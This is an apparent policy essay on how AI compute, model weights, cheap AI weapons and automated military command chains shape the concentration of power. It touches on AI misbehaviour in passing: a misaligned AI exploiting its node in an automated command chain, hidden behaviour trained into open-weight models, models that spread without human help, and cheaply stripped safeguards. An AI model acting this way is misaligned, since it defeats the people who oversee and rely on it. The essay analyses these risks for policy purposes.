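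Anthropic rents computing power from a competitor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had absorbed xAI, a rival AI developer now called SpaceXAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

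Musk later described a shorter commitment for Colossus 1, a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice after the 180 days, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging", but said SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight. Anthropic would find it hardest to replace that compute during such a shortage. In both versions, SpaceX can reclaim the data centre within a year.

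SpaceX is also physically able to cut the power without waiting 90 days. Its staff could do it in an afternoon, and any dispute over damages would come later. The restraints on SpaceX are the contract, the courts, its reputation with other customers and about $15 billion a year in rent. Switching off the chips would also give it only limited power over Anthropic. The copies of Anthropic's Claude models running on those chips would stop, but SpaceX wouldn't get a copy of Claude or any control over the copies running elsewhere.

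How much losing Colossus 1 would hurt Anthropic depends on what else it can rent. Colossus 1 provides about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's compute quadruples every year, that is about two months of growth. Anthropic has other suppliers, and Amazon matters more than SpaceX. Amazon's Indiana campus held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or around 40% of what Anthropic used. Apparently all or most of it was for Anthropic. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose money by damaging it. Moving work between suppliers takes time, because software that runs well on one kind of chip may need changes to run on another.

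A developer can reduce this dependence by buying its own chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 and that OpenAI was reportedly interested in owning compute too. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, goes further, saying that the AI labs are becoming hyperscalers (the largest data centre companies). If so, the table's last column will soon be out of date. A developer that owns its chips can keep a model running without a competitor's permission, though it still needs electricity and replacement chips.

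### Could two developers end up using most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works out what would happen if two developers started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year, because 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33. After *t* years it would be

share = 20% × (4/3)*ᵗ*

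The formula gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The result passes 100% about seven months later, so the two developers cannot keep growing at that rate for six years.

Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the developers only tripled their compute each year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would reach 50% after five years. If their compute grew at the same rate as the total, their share would stay at 20%.

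Some evidence suggests the gap is real for now. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and reports that OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Compute can grow faster than spending because chips get cheaper for the same performance. Customers are paying for much of this spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

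The supply of chips would eventually stop the trend. Two developers with a small share of the world's compute can grow quickly by taking chips that would have gone to others, but once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. In 2026 it was already spending at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

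The trend could also end much earlier. Google and Meta own around a third of all AI compute and have AI labs of their own, so they may prefer to use their chips themselves. Customers could switch to cheaper open-weight models, or investors could lose patience. A government could block the largest contracts. Even if the two developers reached 80%, they might still rent most of their compute, and then a few owners acting together could shut down most of the world's frontier AI.

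### Electricity and territory

A power company can stop a data centre faster than any chip supplier can. Batteries and diesel generators usually keep a site going for hours or a few days before it shuts down. Some operators generate their own electricity. xAI brought gas turbines to Memphis because the local grid could not supply enough power quickly, although it then needed a steady supply of gas. A large developer also spreads its work over many sites. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and no single local utility provides all of it.

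Power companies seldom choose whom to cut off, because rules oblige most of them to serve paying customers. In an emergency, the decision usually passes to a government. Foreign governments also have limited influence through fuel supplies. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail AI data centre construction, though it could slow construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

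A government can send police to a data centre on its territory within hours. Bogaart and colleagues report that, according to customs records, about 10% of the AI compute the world has acquired since 2022 seems to have ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many of them are slower models.

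This does not contradict an earlier estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5%, because that estimate counts the chips they have bought and leaves out smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. China is far behind on either measure. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

A company's home government has a different kind of control from the government of the country where its machines are. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the two across 14 layers of the AI supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one involves production or operations there. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its own companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection guarantees a government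 control.

If an American company runs a data centre abroad, Washington can give orders to its executives and the host government can occupy the building. Washington might be able to have the machines switched off remotely, but it could not easily get them back. The host could seize the machines, but it might have no engineers to run them and no new chips to replace them. For most of the world's AI compute, the same government has authority over both the company and the site, so control is not divided in this way. The American government can use export law against foreign buyers and even against its own AI developers, and it can also use ordinary courts and police.

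Taiwan has a much smaller share of the data centres but matters far more in production, because its factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. A blockade of the island would cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, but existing data centres would keep running. China would not necessarily gain. Epoch AI traced chips through the wider economy and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

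China also has chokepoints. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, China has about 90% of the rare earths that semiconductor manufacturing requires, and American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials there. Even this small share matters because a factory can stop if it runs out of one chemical. China restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025, and in May Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week because it ran short of magnets. Chipmakers need much smaller quantities than carmakers do, so they can stockpile more easily.

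Beijing has also limited what Chinese companies buy. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026), a newsletter article that cites Reuters, describes about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stored in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. The Chinese government had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

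### How compute becomes labour

Shares of compute are hard to picture as power. It helps to ask how many copies of an AI system a given number of chips could run at once. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations. Suppose someone has a million H100-equivalents, with these properties:

- Each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed.
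- The chips achieve 20% of that speed in practice.
- The model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token.
- Each copy produces 50 tokens per second.

The chips together then perform

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second

Dividing by the operations per token gives a billion tokens per second, enough to run 20 million copies at the same time at 50 tokens per second each. Copies can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so 20 million copies could put in as many hours as 84 million full-time workers.

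This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes a model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight. A model ten times as demanding would cut the number of copies from 20 million to two million, while running each copy of the original model at 25 tokens per second would double the number to 40 million. The same chips would run only a million copies at 10% utilisation, 10¹² operations per token and 100 tokens per second, but 160 million at 40% utilisation, 10¹¹ operations per token and 25 tokens per second. The assumed chip speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is cautious, since an H100's rated speed for 8-bit operations is almost twice that.

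Counting operations is also a crude way to measure what chips can do. A chip running a model often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, especially with long documents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so counting operations alone would have missed much of the increase.

The number of copies doesn't measure how well each one works. Twenty million copies that needed constant checking might replace few workers, and copies can't unload a ship without robots, however many there are. Developers also need much of their compute for other things. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, which on the same assumptions left enough for about 17 million copies to serve its customers. The 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 could run about six million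 copies. If SpaceX took the data centre back, those copies would stop unless Anthropic found other chips for them.

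## How AI and cheap weapons spread beyond their first owners

Models, and the knowledge of how to build them, spread much more easily than chips do. Even if Anthropic lost Colossus 1, it would still have Claude's weights and could load them onto other chips, as could anyone who had stolen them. Some useful weapons also need so little compute that they don't need a data centre. This works against the concentration that a narrow chip supply chain produces. It is less clear how far it spreads hard power, because someone with a model and ten chips can do far less than someone with the same model and a million chips.

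### Copying a model

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief could send that much data in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers can limit how much data leaves their buildings, but ordinary training produces many copies because developers spread the weights across many chips and repeatedly save snapshots. Barnett adds that a developer's staff could take a copy much more easily than an outsider could. Nobody has yet found a way to prove to others that every copy of a model is gone.

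Developers who release open-weight models spread copies lawfully and in public. A rival can also copy much of what a model does without its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to harvest answers from American models. Distillation gives the copier less than stealing the weights would, because the copier still needs chips to train its own model.

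### Training with fewer chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a capability first needs 100,000 chips, and the length of the training run and the speed of the chips stay the same. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until 100 chips are enough is

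*t* = ln(100,000 / 100) / ln(*r*) = ln(1,000) / ln(*r*)

This takes 6.3 years at a factor of 3 a year, 3 years at a factor of 10, and about 20 months at a factor of 60, the top of Barnett's range. If chip speed also doubled every two years, the slowest case would take 4.8 years instead of 6.3.

A small company or a well-funded criminal group could obtain a hundred chips, so a government that relied on the size of training runs to find dangerous projects would lose the ability to detect them in two to six years. That range is too wide to plan around. Past progress may not continue at the same rate, and some improvements may work only in very large training runs.

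When small and large owners can both use more efficient training methods, the relative gap in their effective compute stays the same. After three years of tenfold annual efficiency gains, 100 chips can do what 100,000 did at the start, and 100,000 chips can do what would have taken 100 million. The small owner reaches the old frontier, but the large owner still has 1,000 times as much effective compute. If the large owner keeps its best methods secret, the gap grows.

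Smuggling chips and spreading training across many sites both help people use many chips without a government noticing. Barnett points out that smuggled chips leave investigators no formal records to follow. He also stresses that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, even if governments can see most of the world's supply. If governments lost track of 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would be missing, twice the 100,000 that Barnett says a frontier model may take to train.

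A building with 200,000 chips would be hard to hide because of the electricity they use. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly over very fast cables, so they have to be close together. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and share its changes only occasionally. A thousand sites with 100 chips each might then do the work of one giant data centre, although training would take at least as much compute in total. According to Barnett, frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on such methods. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it.

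### What governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. In his paper, he examines whether governments could still impose such a halt if they later decided they had to. The plan he considers would have them ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all sizeable clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper or easier to spread across many sites. Rival states would check each other's compliance, and people could keep running existing models.

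The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to restrain than running the finished model. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. A government that wants to prevent training has to watch a small number of enormous sites, whereas one that wants to stop people from running a finished model has to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy.

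Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this ability and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in training efficiency; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release or theft of its weights; the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help |
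| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; scattered training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to fool the monitoring of chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; a lack of credible punishment for violations |

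Everything in the first row is information. A government can confiscate chips or change its mind about inspections, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded or make researchers forget a method. Barnett is less certain about hardware. He classes the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that their widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

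These ratings are one researcher's judgements. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He concludes that governments should act early, while the measures are still cheap.

However, another drawback of the measures is that they would concentrate hard power further. Barnett wants governments to keep the chip supply chain narrow and steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of owning them. That would make dangerous projects easier to find, but newspapers and opposition parties would then run their AI on machines that somebody else could switch off.

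### How far open-weight models trail

The spread of AI matters more because freely available (open-weight) models are months, not years, behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

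The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Most of the other major releases Raschka examined, going back to 2024, were between two and six months behind when they came out.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in hacking and related skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a gap of 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to ability on new problems.

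Even the longer figures omit unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with them. If a frontier developer kept its best model for its own use, outsiders could not measure how far behind it they were or train their own models on its answers.

### Chinese models in American companies

Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, a company that wants to avoid depending on an American AI supplier may end up depending on a Chinese one. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results of an inquiry into Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Republican chairmen of two committees had opened the inquiry in April. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese open-weight models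 for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that businesses choose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that much of this use is hard to track, so the three cases are better evidence of why businesses choose the models than of how many do.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. An AI model may be harder to find, since a company can rename it and build it into other products.

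But an open-weight model gives its maker less hard power than a rented one does. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that runs on Airbnb's own chips. It can block the release of later versions, and Chinese developers can tighten their licences, as some have done for large commercial users. American companies would then have some months to replace an ageing model. The developer would have much more control if it had trained hidden behaviour into the model, and the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may not detect every difference in how Chinese models behave.

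China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. Until final rules arrive, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. The draft would also ban some exports outright, including the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

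New open-source releases of restricted technology would need a licence, but the Chinese government intends to grant it automatically and almost at once, according to the commerce ministry's answers in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). An automatic licence changes little today, but officials could later stop issuing it automatically. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it can cut off the supply, without doing so now.

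Two months earlier, Webster (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's leaders want both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The draft fits that account because it leaves foreign users most free to use Chinese AI through online services. Beijing could order a company to cut off those services at any time, but it could not withdraw weights that users had already downloaded.

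### Weapons that need little compute

Controlling compute would give control of weapons only if good weapons needed a lot of compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy has wrongly assumed they do. The title refers to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the "mirage" is the belief that an AI system is dangerous mainly in proportion to the compute used to build it. Officials like compute limits because compute is much easier to measure than what someone intends to do with a small model.

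Gupta and Reddie's best example is Ukraine. Its army uses models with millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs, and runs them on small Nvidia computers. Each has about a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200 chip, so 100,000 of them have about as much as 7,000 H200s, or less than 3% of Colossus 1. Gupta and Reddie also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Training a model like that depends far more on having the right pictures than on having a huge data centre.

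Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a small AI model on board can keep the drone on its target for the last stretch. A drone that costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars can destroy a vehicle worth millions. An army that faces thousands of these drones has to spread out, hide its vehicles and change how it moves supplies, regardless of who owns the world's largest data centres.

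Even with small models, the owner of a cheap weapon still depends on other people. Drones need motors, batteries and explosives, and China makes most of the world's magnets for small electric motors. As a state, Ukraine also has factories, tax revenue and allies. A rebel group could copy its software in an afternoon but would struggle to build a million drones a year. Cheap AI weapons therefore spread power among states, including fairly poor ones, more readily than from states to their citizens. They are also more useful for stopping an army than for governing a city afterwards.

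Cyberweapons can spread further because they need no factory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model turned public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches in the autumn of 2026 at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

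The cyber cases fit Gupta and Reddie's argument less well than the drones do. Training a model that can write such attacks took far more compute than training a drone's target finder, so chip controls may have delayed it. But the controls could do little once the weights were public. The committee says a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to remove a public model's safeguards.

### The same model on more chips

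Suppose two countries run the same open-weight model, and one has five million H100-equivalents while the other has 50,000. On the earlier assumption that a million chips can run 20 million copies, the first country can run 100 million copies and the second one million. The copies are equally capable, but the first country has a hundred times as many to write software, study intelligence reports or design weapons. It could also run fewer copies and let each work on a problem for longer, which often improves the result.

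The value of a hundredfold advantage in AI copies depends on the task. Suppose a smaller country runs a million copies and a larger one runs 100 million, each searching an enemy's network for a way in. If each copy has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of finding one, a million copies are almost certain to succeed, and the other 99 million add almost nothing. If the chance is one in 100 million, the smaller country succeeds about 1% of the time and the larger one about 63%. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the real advantage would probably be smaller in the second case. Still, wide access equalises power most where one success is enough and fairly easy to achieve, which includes some of the most dangerous uses of AI. It equalises power least where countries compete by volume, as in manufacturing or research.

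The value of a lag varies just as much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that length doubles every *d* months for closed models, the lag gives them an advantage of

2^(4.4/*d*)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, Mozilla's figure, then open models' lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

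For tasks that both models can do, the gap hardly matters. An army whose drones already recognise tanks gains little from a model that is four months newer. In cybersecurity, a few months can matter a great deal if defenders use them. The chairmen warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in this field. Their example is a Zhipu model that could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous to release five months earlier. Five months is close to Barry's six to seven, and in that time a software company with early access to the stronger model could find and fix many of its own flaws. But a hospital that installs updates once a year would still be exposed when the open-weight model arrived.

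## Chains of command in automated armed forces

Even a Ukrainian drone that guides itself for the last stretch of its flight needs a person to launch it, fly it most of the way and choose its target. As long as weapons need people for these tasks, an order has to pass through many people before anyone fires. Automation removes people from that chain, so a commander, a plotter or a hacker needs to control fewer of them.

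### How an order reaches a weapon

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes armed forces as networks of nodes, which are the people or machines that receive orders and pass them on. When a commander orders the capture of an island, a headquarters breaks that order into smaller orders for its units, which break them down again, until someone is told to sail to certain coordinates or fire at a certain target. The commander controls the force only because each node translates its orders faithfully.

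People at every level have a little room to depart from their orders. Torges mentions that they can question an order that doesn't fit conditions on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse a plainly unlawful one. Open refusal is rare, but quieter departures are common. Steckler (2026) draws on his service as an army aviation officer in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study. He writes that the US Army spent about a decade trying to pair its Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, and some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis of Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

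Procedures also slow orders down. Before an army crew flies a medium-sized drone, it normally needs an approved schedule, a risk assessment, a mission briefing, and maintenance and preflight checks. The crew of an armed aircraft usually needs clearance before it fires. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Each step gives someone a chance to notice a mistake, but a long wait can let a target escape or leave soldiers without help.

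People can also stop bad information from reaching their superiors. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and untested. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he discounted the alert and did not report it to his superiors, so they never had to decide whether to retaliate.

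### Replacing the wingman, the unit leader and the headquarters

Torges describes what happens as perfectly obedient machines replace people who might hesitate to follow orders, starting with the pilots who fly beside a lead aircraft. In the "loyal wingman" model, which the US Air Force is pursuing in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed jet directs a handful of autonomous drones instead of human wingmen.

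The next role to be automated is the unit leader's. A lead machine, such as a large drone that carries smaller ones, receives an objective like suppressing the air defences in one sector. It then decides where each drone goes and what it attacks. A human still sets the objective but no longer sees or approves each step. In principle, another machine could coordinate several of these lead machines, and machines above it could do the same at each higher level, until the headquarters is automated too and the only person left in the chain of command is at the top.

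Suppose an air force has 1,000 aircraft with one pilot each. If each pilot instead flies one aircraft and leads four drones, a force of the same size needs 200 pilots. If each operator directs a swarm of 50, it needs 20 operators, and with an automated headquarters it needs only one person. When a swarm operator refuses an order, 50 aircraft stay on the ground instead of one, but a leader who wants to misuse the force has far fewer people to persuade or replace.

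Torges names three ways to exploit this: an enemy could hack a node near the top, an insider could use the machines for a coup, or a misaligned AI system could use its position against the government. The danger grows well before the headquarters is fully automated, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. That number is close to *k*, the measure of concentration, except that a node can be a machine.

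Armed forces still have good reasons to automate. Machines don't tire or panic, and losing one kills nobody on the side that sent it. Once machine coordination lets one country's forces react faster, its rivals may feel they have to automate too. Torges therefore expects the search for more capable and cheaper forces to concentrate power, even if nobody intends it.

### Three safeguards from nuclear command

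Nuclear weapons created a similar problem decades ago, since a handful of people control overwhelming force. Torges sorts the safeguards that nuclear states developed into three types:

- Integrity of command ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic codes that prove who sent an order, and on protecting the systems that carry it.
- Containment ensures that one compromised node causes only partial damage. It limits how much of the force each node can reach and avoids weaknesses that all the nodes share.
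- Soundness of command checks the orders of the people at the top. It may require more than one person to commit the force, or allow those below to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

A simple calculation shows how much containment can achieve. Suppose ten control nodes each direct a tenth of a force, and an attacker has a 5% chance of seizing each one, independently of the others. To control most of the force, the attacker needs at least six:

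P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, *i*) × 0.05*ⁱ* × 0.95¹⁰⁻*ⁱ*, for *i* = 6 to 10, ≈ 0.0000028

That is about 3 in a million, compared with 5% if a single node controls everything.

The drawback is that the attacker is more likely to seize part of the force, with a 40% chance of taking at least one of the ten nodes. On average the attacker gets 5% of the force either way, but nine loyal nodes have a good chance of defeating the tenth. The benefit also depends on how much of the force the attacker needs. If three nodes could seize the capital before the other seven reacted, the attacker's chance of success would be about 1.2%, which is far from negligible.

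Shared weaknesses matter even more. If all ten nodes run the same software and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that opens it, the attacker has a 5% chance of seizing all ten, so separating the nodes gives no protection against that attack. Even a one-in-a-thousand shared flaw would be over 300 times as likely to give an attacker most of the force as separate break-ins at six of the ten nodes. An army with ten nodes gains more from making them different than from adding an eleventh.

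Jamming may also limit the reach of a hacked headquarters somewhat. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. A hacker who seized a headquarters could not redirect a swarm that had lost contact with it. But the swarm's own commanders could not recall it either, so its behavior would depend more on the software and instructions it had at launch.

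Torges concludes that armed forces have good incentives to adopt the first two safeguards. Authentication stops hackers and rivals from giving orders in a commander's name, and containment stops one disloyal general or compromised machine from taking over the whole army. But Torges may be too optimistic about the more expensive part of containment, which is using different kinds of software. Ten kinds of software need ten sets of tests and updates, and Steckler notes that each unique system makes the drones harder to supply. Commanders who want containment may therefore still buy the same software for all their machines.

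Unlike authentication and containment, soundness of command restrains the commander, who usually has to agree to the restraint. Suppose a president orders an automated army to arrest the opposition. The order passes authentication because it is genuine, and containment doesn't stop it because no node is compromised. The arrests can be stopped only if a second person has to approve them or someone further down the chain can refuse.

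The nuclear record supports Torges on this point. The United States and China take great care over who can use their nuclear weapons, but both place few formal checks on the leader who can order a launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine treats nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. No other official has to consent to a launch. Missile crews work in pairs, but this mainly guards against a rogue officer. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

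The usual justification for this is speed. A president who believes that missiles are coming may have only minutes to respond, and a second signatory could be out of reach. If two officials must approve every order, and each independently approves 5% of unlawful orders, then 0.25% of unlawful orders get through instead of 5%. But if each official is also unreachable 5% of the time, the rule blocks about 10% of lawful orders. That could be a serious problem in a nuclear attack or a fast-moving naval battle. It is much less serious when a government wants to send armed machines into its own capital, because it can usually wait an hour for a second signature.

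Leaders might also accept a check on themselves to bind their successors. A president who expects the other party to win the next election has a reason to require a second signature for domestic deployments, and a legislature could make that requirement a condition of funding the machines. The requirement would be easier to establish before the machines arrived than after a leader had come to rely on them.

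### How far weapons are automated

No army is close to the end point that Torges describes. By Steckler's figures, Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. But every unmanned system in the war still needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more. A new pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective. Many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which defeats jamming without autonomy.

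AI helps guide drones at the end of their flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300 a drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remained imprecise. The same pilots could then get around five times as many drones to their targets. An army therefore already needs fewer people for a given amount of force, even though each drone still has a pilot. Drone swarms are less mature, and the chief executive of The Fourth Law called claims about them "overstated" in January 2026.

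People disagree over whether some weapons already count as autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the standard definition, which is that an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets or performs some other significant function without human oversight. The New York Times had reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026. Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, was unsure whether the drone met the definition. It homed in on propane tanks, but a person had chosen that kind of target and pointed the drone towards a particular petrol station. An older Israeli weapon, the Harpy, similarly circles until someone switches on an air-defence radar, then crashes into the radar.

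American policy leaves room for the same disagreement. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The main rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls this wording deliberately loose because it does not say which levels are appropriate. A commander could therefore argue that setting a swarm's objective is enough. The Trump administration kept the Biden-era directive but required updates by September 2026.

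The most advanced American step up Torges's ladder is the loyal wingman, an unmanned aircraft meant to fly with jets such as the F-35. The defence company Anduril makes one, the YFQ-44A. Steckler thinks such large aircraft will probably have capable autonomy soon, because they can carry powerful computers and many sensors, which small, cheap drones cannot. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30% worse than laboratory versions. Armed forces may therefore have many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones. Counting drones would then understate automation, because the few autonomous ones would be among the most powerful.

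In June 2026 President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026).

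The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would have a four-star chief, and its stated purpose is to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology, as Oliverio reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Two months later it was still a proposal, and Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes the next steps. Central purchasing could get useful drones to soldiers sooner. It could also lead the army, navy and air force to buy the same software, which would make any flaw in it more dangerous because all three would share it.

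### Drone makers and the pace of change

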